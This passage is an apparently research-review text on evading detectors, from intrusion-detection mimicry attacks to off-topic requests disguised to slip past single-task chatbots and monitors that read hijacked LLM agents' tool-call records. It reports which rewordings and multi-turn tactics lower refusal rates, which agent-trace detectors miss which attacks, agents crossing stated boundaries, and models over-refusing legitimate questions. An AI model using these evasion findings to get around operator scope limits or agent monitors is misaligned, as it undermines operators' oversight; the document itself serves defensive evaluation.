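Many newer detectors connect events far apart in time by building a provenance graph. Its points are processes, files and network connections, and each line between two points is a recorded event. If a browser downloads a program that opens a password file an hour later, the graph still links the browser to the password file, whereas a window of six calls would be too short to include both events.

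In 2023 Goyal and colleagues found that imitation attacks evaded all five of the graph-based detectors they tested. The 100% success rate is based on narrow evidence, because one of their two datasets contains a single attack scenario recorded 100 times and they used only one intrusion from the other. They also had to rebuild or approximate three of the five detectors because they could not run the originals, the same obstacle that had limited Wagner and Soto in 2002. In most of their experiments, they assumed that the attacker could read the system's logs. In a small live demonstration on virtual machines, attacks that relied on less knowledge mostly succeeded.

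The logs still contained the attack's events. The detectors missed them because they condense a large graph into a short numerical summary before judging it, which discards much of the context. A better design could in principle use the differences between the attack and legitimate activity that remain in the data. Goyal and colleagues suggested judging individual points, lines or small parts of the graph, and tracing suspicious activity back to its root cause.

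Several teams have since tested new detectors against the 2023 attack. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) present SHIELD in *From Alerts to Intelligence*. SHIELD reads the logs as text instead of applying machine learning to a graph. A neural network trained on attack-free logs first picks out periods that seem to contain an attack. SHIELD then narrows these down to the most suspicious events and their surroundings, and gives them to a language model with a profile of normal activity. The language model identifies the malicious processes and files and describes what the attacker did.

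On one dataset, Sun and colleagues added up to 4,000 fake events to the attack. SHIELD's results did not change until they added more than 1,000. At 4,000, its correct detections fell from 15 to 14 and its false detections rose from 0 to 3, so precision dropped from 100% to about 82%. They credit SHIELD's design for this resistance, in particular the written account, which has to fit the model's verdicts on individual processes and files.

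SHIELD's low number of false alarms is at least as notable as its resistance to imitation. The dataset contains over 800,000 processes, files and other items, of which fewer than 50 are malicious. In the comparison by Sun and colleagues, two recent graph detectors, Flash and MAGIC, had an average precision of about 0.6% and 0.4% on this family of datasets, even when attackers did not imitate normal behaviour. An analyst would have to read roughly 170 alerts from Flash, or 250 from MAGIC, to find one real one, and if nobody has time to do that, an attacker has little need for imitation.

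*ProvAgent* (2026) describes a detector that learns a profile of normal behaviour for each program and raises an alert when a program's behaviour does not match its profile. Adding activity that would be ordinary elsewhere on the machine can therefore make an attack more conspicuous. In a test on the same dataset used to test SHIELD, detection remained stable under the 2023 attack. The method needs a period of clean data to learn from, which an operator may not have if an intruder is already inside.

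The detector in *Beyond Nodes vs. Edges* (2026) combines separate judgments of an item's attributes, its place in the graph and its causal links. It raises an alert when at least four of seven votes go against the item. Adding 1,000 to 5,000 events lowered its overall score modestly, and the real attacks remained visible. This fits Inoue and Somayaji's older proposal to combine detectors that monitor different things.

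All three tests reuse an attack that Goyal and colleagues designed against older detectors. The results show that the new designs fix a known weakness, but an adaptive attacker would look for a different one. In *A Context is Worth a Thousand Lies*, Nasr, Rastogi and Tabiban (2026) found that attacks tailored to four newer detectors, which judge individual points in the graph, reduced the detection rate by 59% on average. Judging smaller parts of the graph, as Goyal and colleagues recommended, is evidently not enough by itself. The four did not include any of the three detectors above, so it is not known how those three would perform against an attack made for them.

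Small changes to an attack would also evade many hand-written detection rules, according to an analysis of public rules cited in *SoK*. *SoK* concludes that, in the settings researchers have evaluated, neither learned nor rule-based detection was "robust by construction".

### The cost to a real attacker

From pH to the graph detectors, a high detection rate on recorded attacks has been a poor guide to how well a detector works against an attacker who adapts to it. More detailed records have repeatedly made imitation harder, and for one goal on one server they made it impossible, even for an attacker who could forge return addresses. An operator would also want to know how much extra effort a detector requires of an attacker, and how many attackers would give up or make a mistake, but the experiments offer only proxies for these.

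Wagner and Soto needed a few hours, but they had the detector's source code and its learned database. They did not study how much knowledge or effort an outsider would need, or what share of real vulnerabilities would give an attacker enough control. Gao and colleagues counted system calls and measured the size of the data an attack would have to carry. Those numbers matter if space is limited, but a program can make 28 calls almost as easily as six.

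Goyal and colleagues provide one hint that expertise matters. They ran a general-purpose method for fooling graph classifiers against one of the simpler detectors, for seven days in each of several configurations, and it never succeeded. But the method was designed to make far smaller changes, so its failure is only weak evidence of what other automated methods could do.

None of these studies asked skilled attackers to get past a detector on an unfamiliar machine while counting their hours, their failed attempts and the alarms they set off. The closest was an exercise that supplied some of the data, in which DARPA, the US defence department's research agency, had a professional team attack a small network and published the recordings. The studies of graph detectors later altered those recordings by adding events, which always succeed in a recording. An attacker on a live machine has to carry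 out each event, and any that goes wrong may crash the program or raise the alarm that the imitation was supposed to prevent.

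## Experiments on language models held to one task

Someone testing a chatbot's limits risks less than an intruder on a live machine, because a refused question doesn't crash anything and the user can usually ask another. Many models restricted to one task will answer questions that are plainly about something else, so attackers often don't need to imitate legitimate use.

### Off-topic requests without disguise

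In *Reducing the Scope of Language Models* (2024), Yunis, Huo and colleagues at IBM compared several ways of restricting a model to chosen tasks. They gave small open models one set of tasks to accept, such as judging whether a film review is positive, and another to reject. They then measured how often each model refused new examples from both sets and kinds of request found in neither.

The simplest method was a system prompt that named the permitted tasks and told the model to answer everything else with "I cannot answer that." Two other methods retrained the model. Fine-tuning trained it on the right response to each request, which was the refusal for rejected tasks. Preference training used a good and a bad response to the same request and trained the model to favour the good one. A fourth method, the probe, left the model unchanged and added a small classifier, which accepted or rejected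 each request based on the model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes a text.

The fifth method, circuit breakers, comes from earlier research on blocking dangerous requests. It retrains the model so that its activations stay the same for accepted requests and become unrelated to the old ones for rejected requests. For the second part, training reduces this quantity:

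max(0, cos(old activations, new activations))

The cosine is 1 when the old and new activations point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Once it reaches 0, the model can no longer give a sensible answer. One model that Yunis and colleagues had restricted to sentiment analysis in this way repeated the word "TV" over and over when asked for a letter to its younger self. An operator would have to catch such gibberish and replace it with a polite refusal.

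Yunis and colleagues tested two scopes on a model with seven billion parameters (adjustable numbers). One scope covered six language tasks, including summarising and continuing a dialogue, and the other covered mathematics and programming. For each scope, they used the other scope's tasks as the examples to reject. The unseen requests were exam-style questions and a mixture of general requests, such as asking for a recipe.

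| Method | Language scope: legitimate requests refused | Language scope: unseen kinds refused | Maths scope: legitimate requests refused | Maths scope: unseen kinds refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt only | 10% | 42% | 16% | 28% |
| Fine-tuning | 1% | 28% | 0% | 52% |
| Preference training | 1% | 54% | 1% | 78% |
| Circuit breakers | 10% | 79% | 16% | 96% |
| Probe | 19% | 91% | 4% | 93% |

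The system prompt alone did much worse than circuit breakers or the probe. Fine-tuned models refused at least 95% of requests of the kinds they were trained to refuse, but for the language scope they refused fewer requests of unseen kinds than models given only the system prompt. The training set for that scope included refusals only for mathematics and programming. A shop that trains its assistant to refuse programming questions therefore can't assume that it will also refuse requests for recipes. In other experiments, where the examples to reject covered more kinds of task, fine-tuning was one of the best methods.

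Yunis and colleagues also restricted a model to summarising news, so that it refused to summarise anything else, and most methods worked with as few as 128 examples. They found circuit breakers hard to tune, so they recommend starting with fine-tuning and a probe unless varied examples are scarce. Circuit breakers and the probe resisted adversarial prompts better than the system prompt or fine-tuning did, but no method was close to perfect. They suggest that circuit breakers resisted better than fine-tuning because fine-tuning changed the model's activations only towards the end of the text, whereas circuit breakers changed them throughout.

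### System prompts with many rules

The system prompts in that study contained one rule, whereas real ones usually contain several. Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) collected prompts from two public platforms for custom chatbots and found that they contained an average of 5.1 objectively checkable rules. They then took the prompt of a real text-adventure game and added between one and 20 simple rules of the form "if this happens, print that". The models followed a few rules reasonably well, but every model's success rate approached zero as the number of rules grew, even though no user in the test was trying to break one.

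The models, which included GPT-4o and o3-mini, are now old, and newer ones can probably keep track of more rules. The result still matters for anyone who adds a line to a chatbot's prompt after each new abuse. In separate tests, Mu and colleagues found that adding a list of banned words made a model more likely to fail.

Training on realistic examples helped considerably. The researchers used 1,850 real system prompts to generate user messages that fit the rules and others that conflicted with them, and trained models partly on pairs of good and bad responses. An eight-billion-parameter Llama model trained this way did better than GPT-4o mini on all their benchmarks, although OpenAI had trained GPT-4o mini to give system prompts priority. Models that reason at length before answering also showed promise. o3-mini was much better than GPT-4o at finding the relevant rule among irrelevant material,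 but its advantage was smaller when a user directly contradicted the rule.

### Gates that learn only from permitted requests

Fine-tuning, preference training, circuit breakers and the probe all need examples of what to refuse, and nobody can collect every kind of off-topic request. The detector by Shaheen and Mendelson avoids this problem by learning only from permitted texts. A tool called a sparse autoencoder first translates the activations in each layer of a language model into about 16,000 features, many of which correspond to recognisable subjects, such as company takeovers. The detector keeps the ten strongest features in each layer, apart from very common ones. It then estimates how likely feature j is to be active in one layer when feature i was active in the layer before:

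p(j | i) = (C(i, j) + α) / (N(i) + αD)

Here C(i, j) is the number of permitted texts in which j followed i, N(i) is the total of these counts for i, and D is the number of features. The constant α keeps pairs that never occurred in training from having zero probability. The anomaly score of a new text is the average of −log p over all its pairs. For example, a pair with a probability of 20% contributes 1.6, and a pair with a probability of 0.01% contributes 9.2. The gate rejects the text if its score exceeds a threshold.

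Shaheen and Mendelson compared their gate with an older method that also needs only permitted texts. The older method fine-tunes a copy of the model on them and measures how much more probability the copy assigns to a new text than the original does. It was almost perfect when the out-of-scope texts came from different sources, such as film reviews against a background of internet discussions, with an AUROC above 0.99. The gate scored between 0.92 and 0.99 on the same tests with the smaller of two models. The gate did better when all the texts were news stories and only one section was in scope, scoring between 0.88 and 0.98, compared with 0.73 to 0.82 for the older method.

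A method's score on distant topics is a poor guide to its performance on neighbouring ones. Style and vocabulary are enough to separate film reviews from discussion posts, but separating business news from technology news requires more detail about the content. The digital-assistant requests on which the gate did badly were harder still. Their scope consisted of 150 specific purposes, from banking to mechanical instructions, and Shaheen and Mendelson argue that the features were too coarse to distinguish them. With a larger model, the share of legitimate requests that the gate flagged fell from 83% to 48%, which is still too high for a shop to accept. If their explanation is right, an assistant with one coherent job is easier to guard than one with dozens of small, unrelated jobs.

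Tests by Sreedhar and colleagues suggest that models have more trouble turning away off-topic requests, or distractors, when they follow naturally from the conversation. After a flight-booking chatbot has confirmed a flight to Miami, a request for a good book is an abrupt change of subject. A question about the best beaches near Miami is also outside the chatbot's job, but it fits the conversation. GPT-4 Turbo turned away 74% of the distractors written by a language model but only 53% of those written by human experts, which tended to be closer to the preceding message. For Mixtral, an open model, the rate fell from 47% to 5%. Models trained on distractors turned away between 75% and 95% of the human-written ones.

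About two thirds of the machine-written distractors broke the rule about the permitted topic, compared with one third of the human-written ones. The others broke rules about the order of the conversation, its tone or specific forbidden subjects. The human test used only 20 banking conversations, with five distractors for each. Also, a travel company might not want its chatbot to refuse the question about beaches.

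### The same question in plain and reworded form

These near misses were not disguised. Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) tested disguise directly in *OffTopicEval* by asking the same off-topic questions in two forms. They wrote system prompts for 21 assistants, including a bank helpdesk, a hotel-booking service and a companion for patients. Each prompt states what the assistant may and may not do and includes a standard refusal and sample answers, so the models' scope was defined much more clearly than in many real deployments.

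The off-topic questions were 3,351 short multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a widely used quiz for language models with subjects ranging from astronomy to law. Each assistant first received them in plain form. A language model then reworded every question for each assistant to look like a request within its scope, while keeping the information requested the same. This produced about 70,000 reworded questions in English. Lei and colleagues also gave each assistant 50 legitimate questions, written by ChatGPT and checked by three people, to see how many it would wrongly refuse.

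| Model | Legitimate questions accepted | Plain off-topic questions refused | Reworded off-topic questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 70B | 99.6% | 69.7% | 4.2% |
| Qwen-3 235B | 99.1% | 99.3% | 28.7% |
| Mistral 24B | 73.1% | 99.9% | 76.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 96.7% | 98.9% | 37.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 64.8% | 97.6% | 92.7% |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% | 63.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.9% | 7.9% | 78.0% |
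| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% | 95.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% | 99.2% |

In a test with only plain questions, GPT-5 would have ranked slightly above Claude Opus 4.1, and Qwen-3 would have shown almost no weakness. But when the questions were reworded, GPT-5 answered more than a third of them and Qwen-3 more than two thirds.

A model's acceptance rate on legitimate questions matters as much as its refusal rate on reworded ones. GPT-4o mini appears to resist reworded questions well, but it also refused 35% of legitimate ones. Of the twelve open models in the main comparison, only Mistral 24B refused more than half of the reworded questions, and it also refused 27% of legitimate ones.

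Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 did well on all three measures, which is good evidence that the other models' failures were avoidable. Gemini refused 99.2% of the reworded questions and only 5.2% of the legitimate ones. The general bound on detection makes this impossible if the two kinds of question look alike, so the text contained a difference that the weaker models failed to use. Different programs wrote the two kinds, so some of that difference may have been in style, and a model could have done well partly by recognising how the questions were reworded.

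That might also explain the strange result for Claude 3.5 Haiku, which answered nearly all the plain quiz questions but refused most of the disguised ones. It may have treated the plain questions as harmless but refused when something in the disguise seemed suspicious. Lei and colleagues do not investigate this.

Disguising the questions also made the answers less accurate, so someone using a bank's chatbot as a free tutor would get worse help. When Lei and colleagues gave five open models both the plain questions and the versions reworded for the bank's assistant, the models' accuracy was 12 to 14 percentage points lower on the reworded versions.

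Longer system prompts improved refusals of plain questions far more reliably than refusals of reworded ones. With only the first paragraph of its instructions, Llama-3.3 refused 18% of plain questions. With six paragraphs it refused 85%, and with all eight it refused 71%. It never refused more than 5% of reworded questions. Mistral 24B's refusals of reworded questions rose from 7% to 84% with six paragraphs, but its acceptance of legitimate questions fell from 91% to 78%.

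Lei and colleagues conclude that reasoning before answering makes models more vulnerable, perhaps because the reasoning can lead a model to justify accepting a request. But their results for individual Qwen-3 models are mixed. In the 32-billion-parameter model, reasoning cut refusals of plain questions from 97% to 38% and of reworded ones from 17% to 4%. In contrast, the 30-billion-parameter reasoning model refused 93% of reworded questions, compared with 24% for the ordinary version, and the 4-billion-parameter one also improved greatly. Lei and colleagues used separately trained reasoning models only for these last two sizes. For the others, they switched reasoning on in the same model. The training may therefore matter more than the reasoning itself, although two models are too few to establish this.

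### After the first failure

In the main test, each question started a new conversation. In a further experiment with a human resources assistant, Lei and colleagues began with a reworded off-topic question that the model had previously answered, then asked another off-topic question. Llama-3.3 had refused nearly all plain off-topic questions when they came first, but it refused only 53% after answering the reworded one. When the second question was also reworded, its refusals fell from 69% to 3%.

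Other models were affected less evenly. Mistral 24B continued to refuse 99% of plain questions, but its refusals of reworded ones fell from 93% to 29%. Qwen-3 30B dropped from 95% to 70%. The experiment covered one assistant and five open models, so it does not show whether Claude Opus 4.1 or Gemini 2.5 Pro would deteriorate in the same way. It does show that the average over 21 assistants hides large differences, because Llama-3.3 refused 69% of the questions reworded for the human-resources assistant, against 4% over all the assistants.

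After a model answers an off-topic question, its answer remains in the conversation and may make it more likely to answer another. Sreedhar and colleagues found that nearly all the models they tested became easier to distract as conversations grew longer. A separate classifier that reads only the latest message would not be influenced by earlier answers, but it would have no way to tell whether a message like "yes, please do that" is on topic.

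The failure rate per question therefore understates what a persistent user could get. If a chatbot has a 95% chance of refusing each disguised question, independently of the others, a user needs 20 attempts on average for one success. If that success weakens later refusals, further successes take fewer attempts. An operator who counts refusals per account could act during those first 20 attempts, while the user is still accumulating refusals.

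### What the repairs cost

Lei and colleagues tried two fixes that need no training. The first follows every user message with a short instruction that directs the model back to its system prompt. The second has the model reduce the user's message to its simplest form, which removes some of the disguise, before deciding whether to answer.

| Model and repair | Legitimate questions accepted | Reworded questions refused |
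|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 70B, no repair | 99.6% | 4.2% |
| with reminder of system prompt | 98.3% | 85.4% |
| with simplified question | 91.4% | 37.1% |
| GPT-5, no repair | 99.1% | 63.4% |
| with reminder of system prompt | 98.2% | 73.4% |
| with simplified question | 98.4% | 74.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, no repair | 96.7% | 37.3% |
| with reminder of system prompt | 56.6% | 93.8% |
| with simplified question | 81.9% | 70.6% |

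The reminder worked very well for Llama-3.3, but it made Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite turn away many more honest customers. Suppose the shop's 10,000 weekly requests include 100 disguised off-topic ones, and the models behave as they did in the test. With Llama-3.3, the reminder would stop 81 more of the disguised requests and turn away about 130 more honest customers. With Flash-Lite, it would stop 56 more disguised requests and turn away nearly 4,000 more honest customers. No shop would accept that to avoid answering 56 trivia questions, but it might if each answer could cost it thousands of dollars.

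The reminder's effect on legitimate questions also depended on the language. For Mistral 24B in English, it raised refusals of reworded questions to 99% and increased the share of legitimate questions accepted from 73% to 80%. In Hindi, the share of legitimate questions accepted fell from 67% to 19%. An operator who tested the reminder only in English would have missed that the chatbot now rejected most legitimate questions in Hindi.

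The fine-tuning result was the most surprising, because the method had worked so well for Sreedhar and colleagues. Lei and colleagues trained two models on 2,000 questions for ten invented assistants, half in scope and half out of scope. Gemma-3 27B's refusal rate then rose from 18% to 35% on reworded out-of-scope questions but fell from 94% to 54% on plain ones. The smaller Qwen-3 4B's refusal rate on plain questions fell from 60% to 3%. One possible cause, which Lei and colleagues did not test, is that the training answers to legitimate questions came from models running without a system prompt, which could have taught the fine-tuned models to ignore it. Fine-tuning is not a dependable repair on its own, and an operator has to measure its effect on both plain and disguised requests.

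### From quiz questions to real attacks

*OffTopicEval* uses harmless quiz questions, which makes the problem look worse than it would be for serious misuse. A model that answers a question about astronomy does the bank almost no harm. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests in any setting, and operators often add classifiers for harmful content, but a trivia question triggers neither safeguard. Lei and colleagues argue that a model which answers a forbidden harmless question lacks the control an operator needs for more complex policies. This is plausible for Llama-3.3, which answered almost everything, but less clear for GPT-5, which might break a ban on trivia and still follow a more important one, such as a ban on transferring money. The experiment cannot distinguish these possibilities because none of its questions were important to refuse.

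Other features of the test probably make the problem look smaller than it is. A program reworded each question once per assistant and did not try again after a refusal, whereas an adaptive attacker would learn from each attempt. Lei and colleagues warn that a high score is "a necessary but not sufficient condition" for calling a model safe in this sense. They got both GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 to answer a programming question outside their scope, but withheld the details. They do not report how many attempts this took, so the examples show only that models scoring 89 and 97 out of 100 can still fail.

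The test of whether the assistants accept legitimate questions was also fairly easy. The 50 legitimate questions for each assistant were clearly written, and the checkers discarded any that were not clearly in scope. Real customers write confused messages that mix several subjects, and a model that accepts 95% of the clear questions may well refuse a larger share of these messages.

The greatest limitation for the shop is that a person could easily have spotted the disguised questions. The researchers themselves say a human reader can see that the underlying request is still out of scope. A reworded astronomy question asks for a fact about astronomy, and this is clear from both the question and the answer. Claude Opus 4.1's 95% refusal rate is therefore not evidence of how well it would detect a false refund claim, whose wording may contain no clue that it is false.

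### Results for models from 2026

Newer models usually follow their system prompts on related tests, though these tests do not reproduce the disguises in *OffTopicEval*. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations with system prompts that contained a rule and user requests that conflicted with it. The rules covered matters such as permitted topics, competitors, confidential data, tool use and the wording of answers. On average, the models followed the rule in 84.6% of these conflicts. Overall scores, which also included conflicts between users and text returned by tools, ranged from 32.9% to 97.8% across models.

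Some requests to break the rule were explicit, and others were indirect, such as asking for "a couple of examples" from a model that must not use the word "example". Phrasing mattered more for some models than for others.

The average of 84.6% is higher than GPT-5's 63.4% on reworded quiz questions, but the two figures are only loosely comparable. Most of the rules in *IH-Benchmark* were not about the scope of a job, each conversation had only one user message, and the indirect requests were ordinary, undisguised phrasings. Models did worst, on average, at obeying restrictions on which tools they could call, which is the most worrying kind of rule to enforce only through the prompt when a shop assistant has a refund tool.

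*Compliance, Capability, and Conflict* (2026) reports a less encouraging result for models that process images as well as text. One type of conflicting user message cut compliance with the system prompt roughly in half. The paper interprets this as a sign that current safeguards respond more to the surface features of a message than to whether it conflicts with the operator's instructions. If so, they have the same weakness that rewording exposed in the 2025 models.

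Agents can also leave their scope without a misleading request. *ScopeBench* (2026) gave agents 30 web-based tasks, both with and without a stated boundary, and recorded whether they crossed it while pursuing their goal. Depending on the model, agents crossed the boundary in an estimated 13.3% to 65.6% of the runs that had one. A model's capability did not determine how well it stayed within bounds. An automatic check found violations in only 4.4% to 32.2% of the runs, and a language model that judged the runs with their full context found 331 more.

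## Tests of detectors that read agents' action records

An agent can leave its scope only through its tool calls. Its action record logs these calls in order, with their arguments and results. A detector can learn what normal tool use looks like and score new records by how well they fit, much as older detectors checked a program's system calls. *Enforcing Benign Trajectories* (Dang, 2026) takes this idea directly from the 1996 work of Forrest and colleagues.

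A narrow scope should make misuse easier to detect, because an assistant with four tools repeats the same few sequences of calls. But the calls also contain names, amounts and free text, and much of the harm an agent can do depends more on these than on which tool it calls.

Nearly all the research concerns prompt injection, so the detectors are meant to catch agents that have started working for an outsider. The tests below don't cover cases where a customer lies to a shop's agent and the agent does its job correctly on false information.

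### Rules learned from normal records

*TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector that derives its own rules. One of the test agents directs patients to the right department of a clinic. It fetches a list of accepted symptom keywords, uses a second tool to find which departments suit the patient's symptoms, and then gets a checklist from each of those departments. The detector needs only the tool calls and their results, which a gateway between the agent and its tools can log. It doesn't need the agent's prompt or reasoning.

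TraceAegis first works out where the order of an agent's tool calls matters. A patient with ankle pain and psychological discomfort, for example, needs both orthopaedics and psychiatry, and the agent may consult either one first. TraceAegis compares many normal records and assigns each tool a level. The keyword tool is on the first level, the recommendation tool is on the second, and the departments share the third because their order varies. TraceAegis then cuts each record into short units that follow the levels in order. This patient's record becomes two units that begin with the same two calls and end in different departments.

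A language model then turns the units into rules. For example, if knee pain led to orthopaedics in one record and arm pain led there in another, the merged rule is that knee or arm pain leads to orthopaedics.

The detector first flags any new record containing a unit that never occurred in normal use, such as a visit to a department before any look-up of symptoms. If every unit is familiar, a language model then checks whether the details satisfy the rule. A record in which back pain led to psychiatry passes the first check but fails the second.

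The second check is more relevant to imitation because it covers harmful records with an ordinary sequence of steps. Liu and colleagues tested both checks on the clinic's agent and on an agent that files purchase requests for a car manufacturer. For each agent, they generated 1,300 normal records, 150 abnormal records with a new sequence, and 150 abnormal records with a familiar sequence but a wrong connection between the steps. At the clinic, the detector using the language model DeepSeek-V3 caught 141 of the abnormal records with new sequences and 148 of those with familiar sequences. DeepSeek-V3 without the rules caught 120 and 113, respectively. For the purchasing agent, the detector using DeepSeek-V3 caught all 150 abnormal records with new sequences and 130 of those with familiar sequences. With the much smaller Gemma-3 27B, it caught only 64 of those with familiar sequences.

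Liu and colleagues also tested the detector at a technology company whose staff staged attacks on an agent that looks for software flaws. The detector flagged 132 of 140 manipulated sequences, but they give no false-positive rate for this exercise.

The wrong connections in these tests were visible in the record, since anyone can see that "back pain" does not match "psychiatry". A false refund claim may not contain a visible mismatch like this.

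### A classifier that reads the text of tool calls

Zavrak (2026), in *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, trains a detector instead of writing explicit rules. The detector represents each session as a graph in which every tool call is a point. A line joins two calls if they are consecutive or if part of the earlier call's result reappears in the later call's arguments. For example, a line joins an order look-up to a refund call that contains the order number the look-up returned.

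A small language model converts each call's arguments into 384 numbers and its result into another 384, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. A neural network then twice adjusts each call's numbers using those of its neighbours in the graph. Finally, it takes averages and maximums across the calls and uses them to estimate whether the session contains an attack.

Zavrak trained the network mainly on RAS-Eval, a benchmark with 80 tasks, such as managing a calendar or files. The benchmark supplied 605 normal sessions and 3,797 attacked ones. Because the network learns from known attacks, it is closer to signature detection than TraceAegis is. A variant that first learned from normal sessions alone did no better once both were trained on all the labelled examples.

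The detector's AUROC was 0.917. It fell to 0.640 when the detector used only the tools' names, the length of each response and a numerical fingerprint of the arguments, without the text. Ensembles of decision trees, a much older technique, reached 0.975 on the text alone, without the graph. The order of the calls evidently added little here, because the attacks mainly changed the tools' inputs and outputs. A detector that used only the sequence of calls, as the first system-call detectors did, would have had little evidence of them.

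The neural network was worst at detecting attacks that altered only the inputs to tools. In one run, it caught 37% of these 57 attacks, compared with 82% of those that altered only the results and 87% of those that altered both. Zavrak suggests that replacing a single value may leave a call within normal variation. For the shop, this could be a refund call with the wrong order number, which is the mistake an operator would most want to catch.

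Zavrak also found that the common practice of splitting sessions into training and test sets at random makes detectors look much better than they are. Sessions of the same task end up in both sets, and because each task tends to use its own set of tools, a detector can score well by recognising tasks it has already seen. One version that did not read the text had an AUROC of 0.898 with a random split. When no task appeared in both sets, its AUROC fell to 0.640, so almost two thirds of its apparent advantage over guessing came from the random split. The AUROC of the version that read the text fell less, from 0.992 to 0.891.

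All the attacked sessions in RAS-Eval came from one language model, while the normal ones came from eight. Even with the stricter split, the detector may therefore have partly learned to recognize that model's writing style rather than signs of an attack. On a second benchmark, with shorter sessions and subtler attacks, no method scored above 0.79.

### What eleven evaluations tested

Both of these evaluations are among the eleven that Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) examined in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*. In the test sets that mixed normal and abnormal cases, attacks or other anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the cases. None of the evaluations varied this share. Six did not test on data from a second benchmark or source, and only Dang's included adaptive attackers. Abbasi and colleagues found the eleven through targeted searches, so they may have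 missed others.

They then ran the missing tests on a set of detectors, most of which they built themselves. For training, they used *AgentDrift* (Pinjari and Saint-Germain, 2026), a benchmark of 12,536 action records that a language model generated for fictional agents in email, banking, web browsing, coding and medicine. It includes normal records, successful attacks, 1,500 records in which the agent resisted an injection, and 1,500 "hard negatives", which are legitimate records whose content resembles an attack.

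Pinjari and Saint-Germain had already found that attacks are harder to detect when normal behaviour surrounds them. Their simple classifier caught 88% of the attacks in which the agent worked for the attacker until the session ended, 23% of those in which it carried on normally for a while before acting, and 8% of those in which it returned to the user's task after one or two harmful steps.

Abbasi and colleagues' basic detector is a logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of a record's features into a probability. The features are the number of times the agent called each tool and ten measures of its behaviour, such as the total number of calls and the share that send or change something. The researchers set the detector's threshold to flag 80% of the attacks in the training data and did not adjust it afterwards. On new records from the same benchmark, the detector had an AUROC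 of 0.879, a detection rate of 77.1% and a false-positive rate of 19.2%.

### Precision when attacks are rare

Let π be the share of sessions that contain a successful attack, d the detection rate and f the false-positive rate. Among N sessions, πN contain an attack, and the detector flags dπN of them. The other (1 − π)N are legitimate, and it flags f(1 − π)N of those. Dividing the true alerts by all alerts gives the precision, and N cancels:

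precision = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

With 1,000 sessions and an attack rate of 2%, there are 20 attacked sessions and 980 legitimate ones. The detector flags 0.771 × 20, or about 15, of the attacked sessions and 0.192 × 980, or about 188, of the legitimate ones. Its precision is therefore 15 out of 203, or 7.6%. The same quantities give the number of false alerts for each true one:

(1 − π)/π × f/d = 49 × 0.249 ≈ 12.2

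The factor of 49 depends only on how rare attacks are, so improving the detector cannot change it. At this detection rate, the detector would need a false-positive rate of about 1.6%, a twelfth of its current rate, to produce only one false alert for each true alert.

An AUROC of 0.879 doesn't show this because AUROC is the same whether legitimate sessions outnumber attacks by 49 to one or by a million to one. Abbasi and colleagues report the following results for several detectors on the same benchmark, with alerts and precision calculated for a 2% attack rate.

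| What the detector uses | AUROC | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Alerts per 1,000 sessions | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour only | 0.830 | 79.5% | 28.4% | 294 | 5.4% |
| Behaviour and tool counts | 0.879 | 77.1% | 19.2% | 203 | 7.6% |
| Behaviour and sequence of calls | 0.936 | 68.2% | 4.5% | 58 | 23.8% |
| Full text of the record | 0.999 | 76.3% | 0% | 15 | 100% |
| Language model judging each action | 0.856 | 84.7% | 22.1% | 233 | 7.3% |

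The perfect precision in the fourth row depended on how the benchmark was made. The sequence detector is the best of the others, but three in four of its alerts are false, and it misses almost a third of the attacks.

By the same calculation, TraceAegis would have much lower precision if abnormal cases were rare. In the clinic test with DeepSeek-V3, where about half the cases were abnormal, its precision was 96.7% and its detection rate was 96.3%, which implies a false-positive rate of about 3.3%. If 2% of cases were abnormal, its precision would be about 37%. *Tether* (2026), a monitor for programming agents, enforces written rules about sequences of actions. In its tests, it caught every violation among the actions it can represent, with false-positive rates between 2.3% and 5.0%. At a 2% attack rate, its precision would be between 29% and 47%.

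How an operator responds to alerts determines whether these figures are good enough. If each review takes five minutes, staff would spend about 17 hours on the basic detector's 203 alerts and find 15 hijacked sessions. A bank might pay for that, but a shop that automatically froze every flagged session would block nearly a fifth of its honest customers. Abbasi and colleagues chose the 2% attack rate for illustration, and the real rate may be far lower. At 0.1%, only one in 250 of the basic detector's alerts would be a real attack.

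Precision also depends on the mix of legitimate sessions. The basic detector flagged 11.8% of ordinary sessions and 38.7% of the hard negatives. At a 2% attack rate, its precision would be 11.7% if all the legitimate sessions were ordinary and 3.9% if all were hard negatives. Even with the same detector and the same number of thieves, a shop whose customers often make large or unusual returns would get many more false alerts than one whose customers do not.

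Raising the threshold may not help these customers much. *DriftNet*, a more elaborate detector by Pinjari and Saint-Germain, made only 14 false alarms in its test, but it rated 12 of them more than 99% likely to be attacks. According to *DriftNet* (2026), the false alarms included agents that applied security patches, cleaned up files or opened unfamiliar websites as part of their job. Each exception an operator adds for this kind of work also helps attackers whose actions resemble it.

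### When the agent gets new tools

Abbasi and colleagues next hid tool names from the detectors to simulate tools that did not exist during training. With every name visible, the sequence detector had an AUROC of 0.936, the basic detector 0.879 and the detector that used only behaviour 0.830. With every name hidden, the order reversed, with the behaviour detector still at 0.830, the basic detector at 0.787 and the sequence detector at 0.674. The order changed when roughly half of the tool calls involved unknown tools.

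The sequence detector represents all unknown tools by one special input, but its training data contained no unknown tools, so it never learned how to handle that input. The basic detector had a similar gap. As a result, both scored nearly everything as more suspicious. The sequence detector's false-positive rate rose from 4.5% to 73.7%, and the basic detector's rose from 19.2% to 65.7%.

A simple repair worked well for the sequence detector. Abbasi and colleagues retrained it with a fifth of the tool names hidden at random, so that it learned to work without them. Its false-positive rate then stayed between 5% and 7% however many names they hid, and its AUROC with all of them hidden rose from 0.674 to 0.794, while its performance on familiar tools did not drop. This benchmark gives each field a completely separate set of tools, and the reversal may be less common elsewhere. A similar test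 on recorded runs of real agents did not reproduce it consistently.

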